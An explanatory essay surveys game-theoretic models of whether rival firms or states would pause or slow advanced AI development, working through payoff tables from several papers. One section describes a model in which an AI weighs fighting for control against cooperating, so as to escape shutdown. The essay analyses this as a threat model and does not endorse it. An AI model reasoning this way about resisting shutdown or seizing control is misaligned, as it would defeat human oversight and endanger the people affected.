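# Would rivals stop or slow advanced AI research? Game-theoretic models and their payoffs

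## The players, their choices and the ranking of outcomes

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists, philosophers and policy researchers use it to study the development of advanced artificial intelligence, and in particular why developers or governments would not stop if they think the technology might destroy them. The usual answer is that each expects a rival to continue. Researchers disagree about whether that expectation is enough to keep everyone from stopping, largely because they differ in how they rank four outcomes for a player: both sides stop, both continue, only the rival stops, or only the player stops.

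In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all economically relevant fields. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue against the standard objection that each state would have reason to break a halt even though all might be better off with one. Two of the seven authors belong to the institute. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a milder proposal to slow progress in AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Fudenberg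 and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, start from that episode and ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

### Who is playing

The simplest model has no rival, so it is a gamble rather than a game. One decision-maker acts for all of humanity and chooses whether to continue AI development, which may bring large gains and may end in a catastrophe that harms everyone. The best choice depends on the odds, the stakes and the decision-maker's risk aversion, which is a preference for a sure thing over a gamble with the same average payoff. With a rival, stopping no longer removes the danger, because the rival may still build advanced AI.

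Fudenberg and Koh put two firms in that position. Each wants to maximise its own profits over time and cares about disaster only because it would end those profits for good, not because other people would die. Fudenberg and Koh deliberately chose a hard case, and they point out that restraint would be easier to support if firms counted any of the wider loss.

In other models, the players are states. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, model two countries competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. They assume that national governments guide their companies' choices. In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*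 (2026), the two countries are the United States and China.

Two players are clearly too few. Roussel and colleagues defend the number by arguing that a very small group of countries holds most of the computing infrastructure and talent, and they expect that adding more players would make a pause harder to justify. They also concede that a government is not one person, and that an American administration facing an election every four years may choose differently from a country planning for the long run. The ranking of outcomes also depends on whether the players are firms or states. A state that fears subjugation by a rival will rank "only we stopped" much lower than a firm that fears losing its market.

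### The two-by-two table

Two players, A and B, each choose whether to race or pause. Racing means continuing development at full speed and accepting extra risk of catastrophe, while pausing means no longer advancing capabilities. They choose once, at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. Each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 3 (best) to 0 (worst). The numbers below are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

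| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this table, each player's first choice is to race alone and win. A mutual pause ranks second and a mutual race third. The worst outcome is to pause while the other side races.

Game theorists look for stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The mutual pause is not an equilibrium, because if B pauses, A gets 2 by pausing and 3 by racing, so A would race. The mutual race is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to pausing alone would drop from 1 to 0. The other two outcomes, in which one player races while the other pauses, are not equilibria, because the pausing player would do better by racing too.

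Racing is the dominant strategy here, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other player does. A player who races instead of pausing gets 3 rather than 2 if the rival pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950.

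### Five rankings of the same outcomes

Nothing about AI forces that ranking on anyone. Move the same four numbers around and the prediction changes completely.

| Game | Both pause | I race alone | Both race | I pause alone | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both race |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Both pause; both race |
| Chicken | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | One races, the other pauses |
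| Deadlock | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Both race |
| Harmony | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Both pause |

In a prisoner's dilemma, promises alone cannot sustain a halt. Even if both governments sign in good faith and believe each other entirely, each still has a reason to cheat. The more firmly A believes that B will comply, the surer A can be of getting its favourite outcome by racing. The agreement would hold only if something, such as a penalty, changed the payoffs.

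In the stag hunt, the top two outcomes swap places, so each player prefers a mutual pause to racing alone. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A player might rank the outcomes this way because it thinks even the winner of a race has a fair chance of catastrophe, and the higher it estimates that chance, the more likely it is to prefer the pause. A mutual pause is stable once it is in place, because neither player gains by cheating. But a mutual race is also stable, because a player who expects its rival to race will race too. Each side therefore needs assurance that the other will pause, which inspectors can provide even without the power to punish. How much assurance they need depends on the sizes of the payoffs. Game theorists call an equilibrium risk-dominant if its action is still a player's best choice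 when the rival is equally likely to pause or race.

Chicken is named after two drivers who head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Both racing is the worst result for each player, so a player who is certain that the rival will race prefers to stop. This predicts that only one side will stop, and that each will first try to convince the other that it cannot stop. If neither succeeds, both may choose unpredictably. In that case, with the payoffs in the table, the equilibrium is for each to race half the time, so both race a quarter of the time.

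The ranking in chicken makes sense only if giving way removes much of the danger, as it does when one car leaves the road. One reckless AI developer may not be much safer than two, so a player who pauses alone may face the same catastrophe and also lose the prize. In the model used by Abraham and colleagues, the shared harm from a catastrophe is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country facing an accelerating rival therefore always does better to accelerate too, and neither chicken nor harmony can arise. They list this assumption as one that future work might change.

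In deadlock, both players prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause. Racing is the dominant strategy, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but neither player would want to sign a treaty to stop. People who think the risk of catastrophe is small and the benefits of AI are large are in effect describing deadlock, even when they talk about an arms race that nobody can escape. Players in a prisoner's dilemma already want a mutual pause and need help achieving it, whereas players in deadlock would first have to be persuaded that pausing is a good idea.

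Harmony is the reverse case. Each side pauses whatever the other does, because racing always looks worse to it, so a halt needs no treaty, inspectors or trust. Roussel and colleagues call their version "Safe Harmony" and find it where the players judge losing control of AI to be so bad that racing offers no worthwhile gain. They also describe a "Trust" world, which is the stag hunt, and a "Preemption" world, in which the mutual race is the only stable outcome. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, but also cases where one side races only because it can see that the other will.

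Researchers often choose the ranking of outcomes when they write an example. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats a race for capabilities as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These labels are sensible, but they are assumptions, and a government deciding whether to limit its AI programme could describe its own position as any of the three games.

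In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show how an argument about AI becomes an argument about how to rank the outcomes. They first model the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They warn readers to put little weight on the numbers beyond their order, and then revise the payoffs.

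- They argue that a race brings grave risks, including AI takeover and preventive war, and lower the mutual race from 2 to 1. The order stays the same, and racing is still dominant.
- They doubt that the winner could really dominate everyone else, since rivals can steal or copy its systems or sabotage its data centres. Racing alone falls from 4 to 3, level with mutual restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, though strictly it is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races.
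- They argue that cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, limits the risks and adds benefits of its own, and raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The result is 5, 3, 1, 0, a stag hunt.

Most of the public argument is about the danger of a mutual race. The first revision makes that outcome worse, but this changes nobody's best choice until a mutual race becomes worse than pausing alone. The comparison between a mutual pause and racing alone matters more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached that comparison sooner, because a lone racer runs many of the same risks of takeover and war, which are reasons to rank racing alone lower too.

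### What a pause is compared with

So far "both pause" has been a single outcome with a single number. Researchers mean at least three different things by it.

A pause can mean that nobody builds the technology and the world stays as it is, or that somebody builds a safer version more slowly. Abraham and colleagues model the second case. In their model, it is certain that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, and each chooses between an "accelerated" strategy and a "baseline" one. Together the countries lose nothing by restraint, because one of them still gets the technology, and with less risk. A pause can also mean a temporary halt, after which the contest goes on, and this is how Roussel and colleagues use the word. In their model, a state that pauses takes the greatest possible care and can still win. If it wins, there is no catastrophe, whereas a win by a racing state carries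 a 15 per cent chance of one. When two states are evenly matched and only one pauses, their formula gives that state about an 18 per cent chance of winning, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot.

An invented example shows how much depends on the definition. Suppose the technology is worth 10 to whoever develops it first and 2 to the other side. A racer beats a careful rival three times out of four, and two players who make the same choice have even chances. Racing creates an expected loss from catastrophe of 3 for each player. In the slower-version case, both players bear that loss whenever either one races, as Abraham and colleagues assume. In the temporary-halt case, they bear it only if a racer wins.

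| Meaning of "pause" | Both pause | I race alone | Both race | I pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds it | 0 | 7 | 3 | −1 | Deadlock |
| A safer version, more slowly | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| A halt for a time | 6 | 5.75 | 3 | 1.75 | Stag hunt |

The technology and the danger are the same in every row, but the players' preferences depend on what a pause means. Both would rather race if it means going without the technology, but if it means a slower and safer version, mutual restraint is their favourite outcome and neither would break it. The loss at which mutual restraint becomes stable also varies widely. It is 2 for the slower version, a little under 2.7 for the temporary halt, and 10 if nobody builds anything, because a lone racer would then give up a prize of 10 by stopping.

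This is a reason to be cautious about the more hopeful results. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues both define restraint so that the technology still arrives. Under their formulas, both players always prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, which rules out deadlock from the start. Neither model accounts for someone who objects to a pause because it postpones new medicines or economic growth. A pause that makes the winner's AI perfectly safe, as it does in Roussel and colleagues' model, is also worth much more than a few years' delay after which nobody knows how to control the systems any better. The ban that the Future of Life Institute proposed has no fixed length, so if scientists never reached agreement, nobody would ever build the technology under it.

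Fudenberg and Koh's model accounts for the downside of delay. Each firm chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparedness, rises at a steady rate slower than racing. Disaster can strike at any moment while the most capable system is above the threshold, and only then. A pause does not end the danger immediately, because existing systems stay above the threshold until it rises to their level. If the leading firm is two units above a threshold that rises by half a unit a year, both firms remain exposed for four years after a complete halt.

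They also study pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety work allows. Pacing gives up some growth. Suppose racing together raises both firms' profits by 4 per cent a year, and safety work moves at half the speed of racing. If both firms advance exactly as fast as safety work allows, they get 2 per cent growth a year and no risk. Switching to a race would add 2 percentage points of growth. If it also brought a constant risk of disaster below 2 per cent a year, both firms would prefer the mutual race, and the ranking would be that of deadlock. Above 2 per cent, both would prefer to pace, though each might still be tempted to pull ahead. Two firms that count only their own profits would therefore accept a 1 per cent annual risk of disaster, which most people would find appalling.

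### When the AI is itself a player

The players in all of these games are people, and AI is the prize or the hazard. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, makes the AI a player too. A human authority either trusts the AI and lets it run or shuts it down preemptively, and the AI either cooperates or fights for control. If the authority trusts the AI and it cooperates, both do well. If the AI fights instead, the result is catastrophic for the humans. If the authority shuts down an AI that would have cooperated, the humans lose its benefits and the AI gets nothing. If the authority tries to shut down an AI that fights, both sides suffer heavy losses.

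Saklakov works out the AI's choice from four quantities: the reward it collects in each period while it runs, the weight it gives to future rewards, the chance in each period that humans switch it off, and the one-time loss from fighting. If the reward is 1 per period, the AI values each period at 99 per cent of the one before, and the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per period, cooperating is worth about 50.25. Fighting is worth 99 minus the loss from the fight, since afterwards nobody can switch the AI off. Fighting is the better choice for the AI if that loss is below 48.75. For a less patient AI, which values each period at 90 per cent of the one before and faces a 10 per cent chance of shutdown per period, the limit is about 3.74.

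The sign of that gain determines whether trust and cooperation form a Nash equilibrium. If the AI would lose by fighting, they do, because the AI has no reason to attack and the humans have no reason to give up its services. If the AI would gain, they do not, because it would exploit trust and the humans, knowing this, would shut it down first. Saklakov also counts a gain of exactly zero as a failure. By the usual definition, trust would still be an equilibrium in that case, but it would depend on the goodwill of an AI that has nothing to lose by fighting.

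The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the chance of shutdown stays the same even when the humans choose trust. Both assumptions strongly favour conflict. If the patient AI succeeded only half the time and got nothing when it failed, its expected payoff from fighting would be at most 49.5, less than from cooperating, even if the attempt itself caused no losses. If trust reduced the chance of shutdown to zero, every AI in the model would lose by fighting, because an AI gains from fighting only by removing the risk of shutdown. Saklakov acknowledges that an AI which expects an attack has more reason to strike, though the formal model leaves this out.

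That brings the game close to the stag hunt, or assurance game, as Saklakov calls it. It has one peaceful equilibrium and one in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. Peace is possible if the AI would lose by fighting, but it is not guaranteed. The humans also have to know that the AI would lose, and Saklakov argues that checking this for a complex system may take more computation than is practical. If they cannot tell, they may shut down an AI that meant no harm.

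## The case that rivals will race even when both fear catastrophe

Governments, too, may attack or break a promise because they expect a rival to do so first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, bases a well-known argument against an AI treaty on that expectation in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He accepts that superintelligence could be very dangerous, and that its developers might have to slow down for six months at a critical moment to make sure they can control it. But he considers an international safety treaty fanciful, because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good.

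Aschenbrenner's reasons are mostly military. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition defeated Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition's weapons were some 20 to 30 years more advanced. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. If AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough. He also expects the leader to be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

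This is why Aschenbrenner thinks a halt to AI development would be unstable. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts in their nuclear arsenals but kept thousands of weapons each, so neither could have gained much by secretly building more. If both had cut to zero, a country that secretly built a few could have threatened everyone else. He thinks a halt would resemble that world without nuclear weapons, because "breakout", as arms controllers call it, would be too easy. A secret crash programme could put a cheat far ahead before anyone responded.

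Aschenbrenner gives two motives for breaking out, the prize itself and the fear that someone else will go for it. If a government is moved only by fear, it is in a stag hunt, and good inspections could be enough to reassure it. If it wants the prize even when it is sure its rival has stopped, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Which game it is in depends on what it expects to happen after it breaks out. The prize is worth much less to a government that thinks a hurried superintelligence would probably escape its control. Aschenbrenner writes that even a narrow victory in a close race would probably be ruinous. But that danger does not by itself remove the temptation to cheat, because a government that cheats after its rival has stopped is not in a close race and could use some of its lead to work on safety.

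Aschenbrenner proposes that an alliance of democracies build a lead of about two years and use part of it for safety work. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting its rules. China would have a strong reason to close the gap before then, and he thinks it could, by building more power stations and data centres and by stealing American algorithms. Trying to build the lead could therefore easily produce the dangerous close race it is meant to prevent.

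### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI and shows how a close race might erode safety. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and later models often start from it.

Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome. If that level is 0.7, the AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

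A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1. Enmity is therefore the winner's advantage in this model, or how much better off a team is when it succeeds instead of a rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

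The last part of the model is the range of team capabilities, which runs from 0 to a maximum that Armstrong and colleagues call μ. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes all of them. A larger μ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both have chosen a safety level of 0.6, and one considers lowering its level by 0.01.

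- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.6 more to it than losing, since a winner at this safety level succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so it gains 0.006.
- It already had an even chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it 0.005.

So the team lowers its safety, and its rival does too. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. In general, when no team knows any capabilities, the safety level is μ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, with a maximum of 1.

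The table applies their formulas with μ equal to 1, and also covers teams that know their own capability or everyone's.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

For a given number of teams, the risk is lower in every column when enmity is 0.5 than when it is 1. At 0.5, adding teams raises the risk, mainly because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from its own carelessness. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, if μ is 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win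 when there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that ignorance is always safest in their model. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is just behind has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. If two bitter enemies have a μ of 2, they take no risk when neither knows any team's capability, but the risk is 33 per cent when each knows its own and 42 per cent when both are public. This is a problem for proposals that rivals open their laboratories to each other. But the comparison is with complete ignorance, which real laboratories are unlikely to maintain, especially about their own capability. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that information about rivals can reduce risk when states learn they are far apart, but increases it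 when they learn they are close together.

The model supports the pessimistic view less strongly than the table suggests, because at the highest enmity a disaster and a rival's success are both worth 0. A disaster is then no worse than losing, even though it might kill everyone. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

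A team that fears catastrophe much more than defeat has low enmity. If the gap in payoff between losing and disaster is nine times the gap between winning and losing, enmity is 0.1. With two teams and a μ of 1, the risk then falls from 50 per cent to zero if neither team knows any capabilities, and from 67 per cent to about 10 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is still 39 per cent. In that case a weak team takes few precautions but believes, correctly, that any rival it beats would have taken even fewer. Mutual fear of catastrophe therefore helps a lot, but it does not always prevent a dangerous race.

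The teams also cannot call off the race. One of them always builds the AI, and a team that takes every precaution still gets the full prize if it wins. As in RAND's two-country model, restraint here means developing AI more slowly and safely, so the model does not address whether the teams would agree that nobody should build it.

### When the cost of ruin drops out

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) makes the bolder claim that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI. In finance, an investor who can choose when to make a risky, irreversible investment usually does better to wait when the outcome is very uncertain, and under some conditions even competitors for a single prize will all wait. Tan's puzzle is why the United States and China are instead speeding up their AI investment while acknowledging that the result could be a global disaster.

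Tan models this as a preemption game, in which two states can each act at any time and the first to act gets the prize. The state that deploys AGI first, the leader, pays for the investment and gains the value of AGI if it can control the system. The other state, the follower, pays nothing and, in the strictest version, gains nothing. If the leader loses control, both states suffer the full harm of the catastrophe.

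Suppose AGI is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the chance of keeping control is 80 per cent and each state would lose 500 in a catastrophe. The leader expects 80 from the prize, minus 100 for the risk of catastrophe and 10 for deployment, which makes −30. The follower faces the same risk without the prize, so it expects −100. Leading has a negative expected payoff, but it is still better than following by 70. If the loss from catastrophe were ten times as large, the leader would expect −930 and the follower −1,000, and the difference would still be 70. Since the danger is the same for both, it cancels out when a state compares leading with following.

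Rivalry can also lead a state to deploy AGI much earlier than it would alone. In Tan's model, the chance of keeping control starts at zero and rises as safety research continues. In one example, the value of AGI stays at 100, and research raises the chance of control to about 10 per cent after one year and 63 per cent after ten. Leading becomes better than following as soon as that chance passes 10 per cent, so a state would deploy after about a year, with a 90 per cent chance of ruin. If ruin is a loss of 500, a decision-maker with no rival would wait at least until the chance of control reached 85 per cent, which would take about 19 years.

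Tan's "suicide region" covers the cases in which AGI is valuable enough to make leading better than following, but not valuable enough to make deployment worth its risks. In the example, when the chance of control is 80 per cent, the region includes any value between 12.5 and 137.5. A worse catastrophe raises the upper limit but not the lower one, which widens the range in which rational states would deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off for it.

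If a state thinks it is more careful than its rival, the loss from ruin no longer cancels out and instead pushes the state towards racing. If the state puts its own chance of keeping control at 80 per cent and its rival's at only 70 per cent, leading is better than following by 120 when ruin is a loss of 500, and by 570 when it is a loss of 5,000. Tan calls the extra amount the "saviour premium", and he cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as people who have justified their companies' work in this way. Both rivals can believe they are the more careful one, even though at most one of them can be right.

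### Leading, following and not building

Tan's arithmetic is correct, but he compares only deploying AGI with letting the rival deploy it. The loss from ruin cancels because somebody builds AGI in both cases, so both states face the danger. If neither state builds it, there is no danger and the loss does not cancel.

Adding that possibility gives a familiar payoff table. Suppose that if both states pause, nobody builds AGI and each state gets 0. A state that races alone becomes the leader, and a state that pauses alone becomes the follower. If both race, each has an even chance of leading, and only the leader pays for deployment. The other numbers are unchanged.

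| Cost of ruin to each state | Both pause | I race alone | Both race | I pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 15 | −20 | Deadlock |
| 300 | 0 | 10 | −25 | −60 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 500 | 0 | −30 | −65 | −100 | Stag hunt |

As Tan says, racing alone is better than pausing alone by 70 in every row. But the kind of game the states are playing depends on the size of the loss from ruin. If the loss is below 175, they prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause. Between 175 and 350, they prefer a mutual pause, but each would gain by breaking it. Above 350, neither would gain by breaking it.

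The boundary at 350 is also where Tan's suicide region begins when AGI is worth 100. The two match because he defines the region as the cases where leading is better than following but worse than nothing, which is the ranking of a stag hunt if both states get nothing from a mutual pause. In that case, wherever Tan finds that rivals will rush into a losing gamble, a mutual pause would also be an equilibrium in the one-off game.

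Tan could reply that no state can choose a mutual pause alone, and that the United States and China are already racing. This is a serious objection, because a state that is sure its rival will deploy AGI can only lead or follow, and fear of ruin gives it no reason to follow. But the objection depends on what states believe about each other. It does not show that a government would break a halt it trusted its rival to keep, and it does not support Tan's conclusion that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That conclusion would be right in a prisoner's dilemma, but in the suicide region a pause could hold with the same payoffs if each side believed the other would keep to it, although getting them to believe that may be very hard.

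Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons leads to the same conclusion. In the Cold War, a state that did not attack first could expect to survive because its rival feared retaliation. Tan gives waiting a value of about 0 in that case, so the cost of ruin affects the decision again. With the numbers above, the prize needed to justify a first strike rises from 12.5 to 137.5. He also accepts that a state would again weigh the full danger if reliable monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy AGI for a long time. He expects this restraint to end when one side gets close to AGI, since the other might then rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat.

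The distinction also matters for warning shots, limited disasters that might frighten governments into cooperating. Tan thinks they would do little, because the estimated harm from ruin cancels out however large it is. But a warning shot could make an agreement possible without being enough to bring one about. Suppose an accident led both states to raise their estimate from 300 to 500. Each would still race if it expected the other to, but neither would now want to break a mutual pause.

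In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, Tan writes that states will race because they see certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse than a high probability of catastrophe. His formulas, however, don't penalize defeat. A follower whose rival succeeds gets 0, the same as if nobody built AGI. Suppose it got −200 instead. In the bottom row of the table, the payoff for pausing alone would fall from −100 to −260, and the payoff for a mutual race from −65 to −145. Wrongly trusting a rival would become much more dangerous, which may well keep states racing. But a state that broke a mutual pause would still go from 0 to −30, so fear of defeat gives it no new reason to cheat.

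### Following the most reckless developer

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives the pessimists a better argument. It treats catastrophe as far worse than defeat and counts its full cost, but its model still produces a dangerous race.

Polborn opens with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled his first reaction as "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to a later history, Compton then set the acceptable risk at about three in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the work went on. Polborn regards that precision as fantasy because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists were using the right model. In a later hydrogen bomb test, the explosion was two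 and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. He suggests that 1 per cent might have been a more realistic estimate of the danger.

The story shows that people will accept some risk to everyone to win a war, but it is not a clear case of two rivals racing despite a shared fear. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote that the same worry contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb. If his memoir is reliable, one of the two sides held back. Germany had also surrendered before the first test in July 1945, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain the final decision to go ahead with it.

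In Polborn's model, each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions any developer chooses. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and those with looser restrictions are more likely to win it. Losing is worth 0 and catastrophe −1, so every developer prefers losing to catastrophe.

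A developer that is stricter than its most lenient rival hurts its own chance of winning without reducing the danger, so it loosens its restrictions to match. All the developers end up equally strict, and how low the risk can go depends only on the one that most wants to win. The others follow even if they care very little about winning.

How far rivals loosen their restrictions depends on how much an advantage improves their chance of winning. Polborn measures this with a number, α. If two developers are otherwise equal and one makes its restrictions 10 per cent looser, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 57 per cent when α is 3, and to 95 per cent when α is 30. The table applies his formula to developers for whom the gap between losing and catastrophe is ten times the gap between winning and losing, with danger assumed to rise in proportion to looseness.

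| Developers | Risk of catastrophe, α = 3 | Risk of catastrophe, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

A lone developer would take no risk, since it has no rival to beat. These figures describe the safest equilibrium. It is always an equilibrium for every developer to drop all restrictions, because no developer can make the world safer by being the only careful one.

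In Polborn's model, the danger is greatest with two developers, whereas Armstrong and colleagues usually find that more teams bring more danger. The results differ because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, so a team with little chance of winning has little reason to be careful. In Polborn's, any developer can destroy everyone, so each faces the full danger of its own recklessness however many rivals it has. Extra rivals only make it less likely that recklessness will win the prize. Whether another developer adds to the danger therefore depends partly on whether a losing project can still cause a catastrophe.

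Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) have since reached a result much like Tan's with a model of competing firms, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race when the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

The 42 per cent figure is the most troubling of these results, because both developers would be far better off with strict rules. They reach that level of risk in small steps. Suppose α is 30 and both have set restrictions that carry a 1 per cent risk, an arrangement worth about 0.04 to each. If one loosens its restrictions by a tenth, the risk rises only to 1.1 per cent, but its chance of winning jumps to 95 per cent and its expected payoff roughly doubles. Its rival then has to respond, and both keep loosening until the added danger of another small step outweighs the gain.

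If they could choose only between the 1 per cent level and the 42 per cent level, neither would want to move to the higher level alone. Each would get 0.04 from mutual restraint, −0.36 from racing alone, −0.39 from a mutual race and −0.42 from restraint alone, which makes the game a stag hunt. The temptation comes from being able to cheat a little. It is especially strong in Polborn's model because a developer's chance of winning depends on the ratio between its looseness and its rival's, so when both are very strict, a tiny change can decide the contest. If small advantages are that decisive in reality, two rivals who both dread catastrophe might be able to maintain a complete halt that each trusted the other to observe, but not an agreement to be careful if neither could detect small breaches.

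## The case that mutual restraint serves each side's own interest

A halt that depends on trust can last only if each side would be worse off breaking it. Some researchers argue that the United States and China are already in that position, because even a selfish government would prefer a mutual halt to winning the race if it understood what superintelligence might do.

### What acceleration gains and what it costs

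Abraham and colleagues model the choice with four quantities. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other, which can still adopt the technology later, gets B. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which accounts for misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. The fourth quantity, x, is the chance that a country on the slower "baseline" strategy still comes first when its rival accelerates, and it is less than a half. If both countries make the same choice, each is equally likely to come first.

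Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. A country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Coming first is worth A − B more than coming second, so the expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also lowers the country's payoff by c. If the gain is greater than c, the country does better to accelerate and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller than c, mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and with their payoffs it is always a stag hunt.

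If the rival is already accelerating, the country raises its chance from x to 0.5 by accelerating too. That is the same gain at no extra cost, so mutual acceleration is an equilibrium however large c is.

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 0.25 × (10 − 2), or 2. The table shows the payoffs when c is below 2 and when it is above 2.

| Shared cost c | Both baseline | I accelerate alone | Both accelerate | I keep to baseline alone | Game |
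|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |

Breaking mutual restraint raises a country's payoff from 6 to 7 when c is 1, but lowers it from 6 to 5 when c is 3. In both cases, a country whose rival is accelerating gets 2 more by accelerating too.

The term c measures only the danger added by hurrying, not the total danger of AGI. Suppose a catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 100. A government that expects a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe with slow development and 31 per cent with fast development greatly fears AGI, but its c is only 1, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Because somebody always builds AGI in this model, fear of the technology favours restraint only if slow development makes it safer.

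Some supporters of racing argue that slowing development would also slow safety research, because researchers need the most capable systems to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. They add that some of the dangers are political, and a faster computer does not help two governments agree on how to avoid a preventive war or give a legislature more time to pass a law.

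The result also depends on how much speed improves a country's chances. If the slower country still had a 40 per cent chance of coming first, accelerating would gain only 0.8, and even a cost of 1 would be enough to support restraint. Abraham and colleagues suggest that speed could help less if hurried development causes minor accidents and a public backlash that slows the country down. They also mention that a follower might do better than the leader by using the leader's work. The gain from accelerating in their formula would then be negative, and the game would become harmony, in which each country prefers to go slowly whatever the other does.

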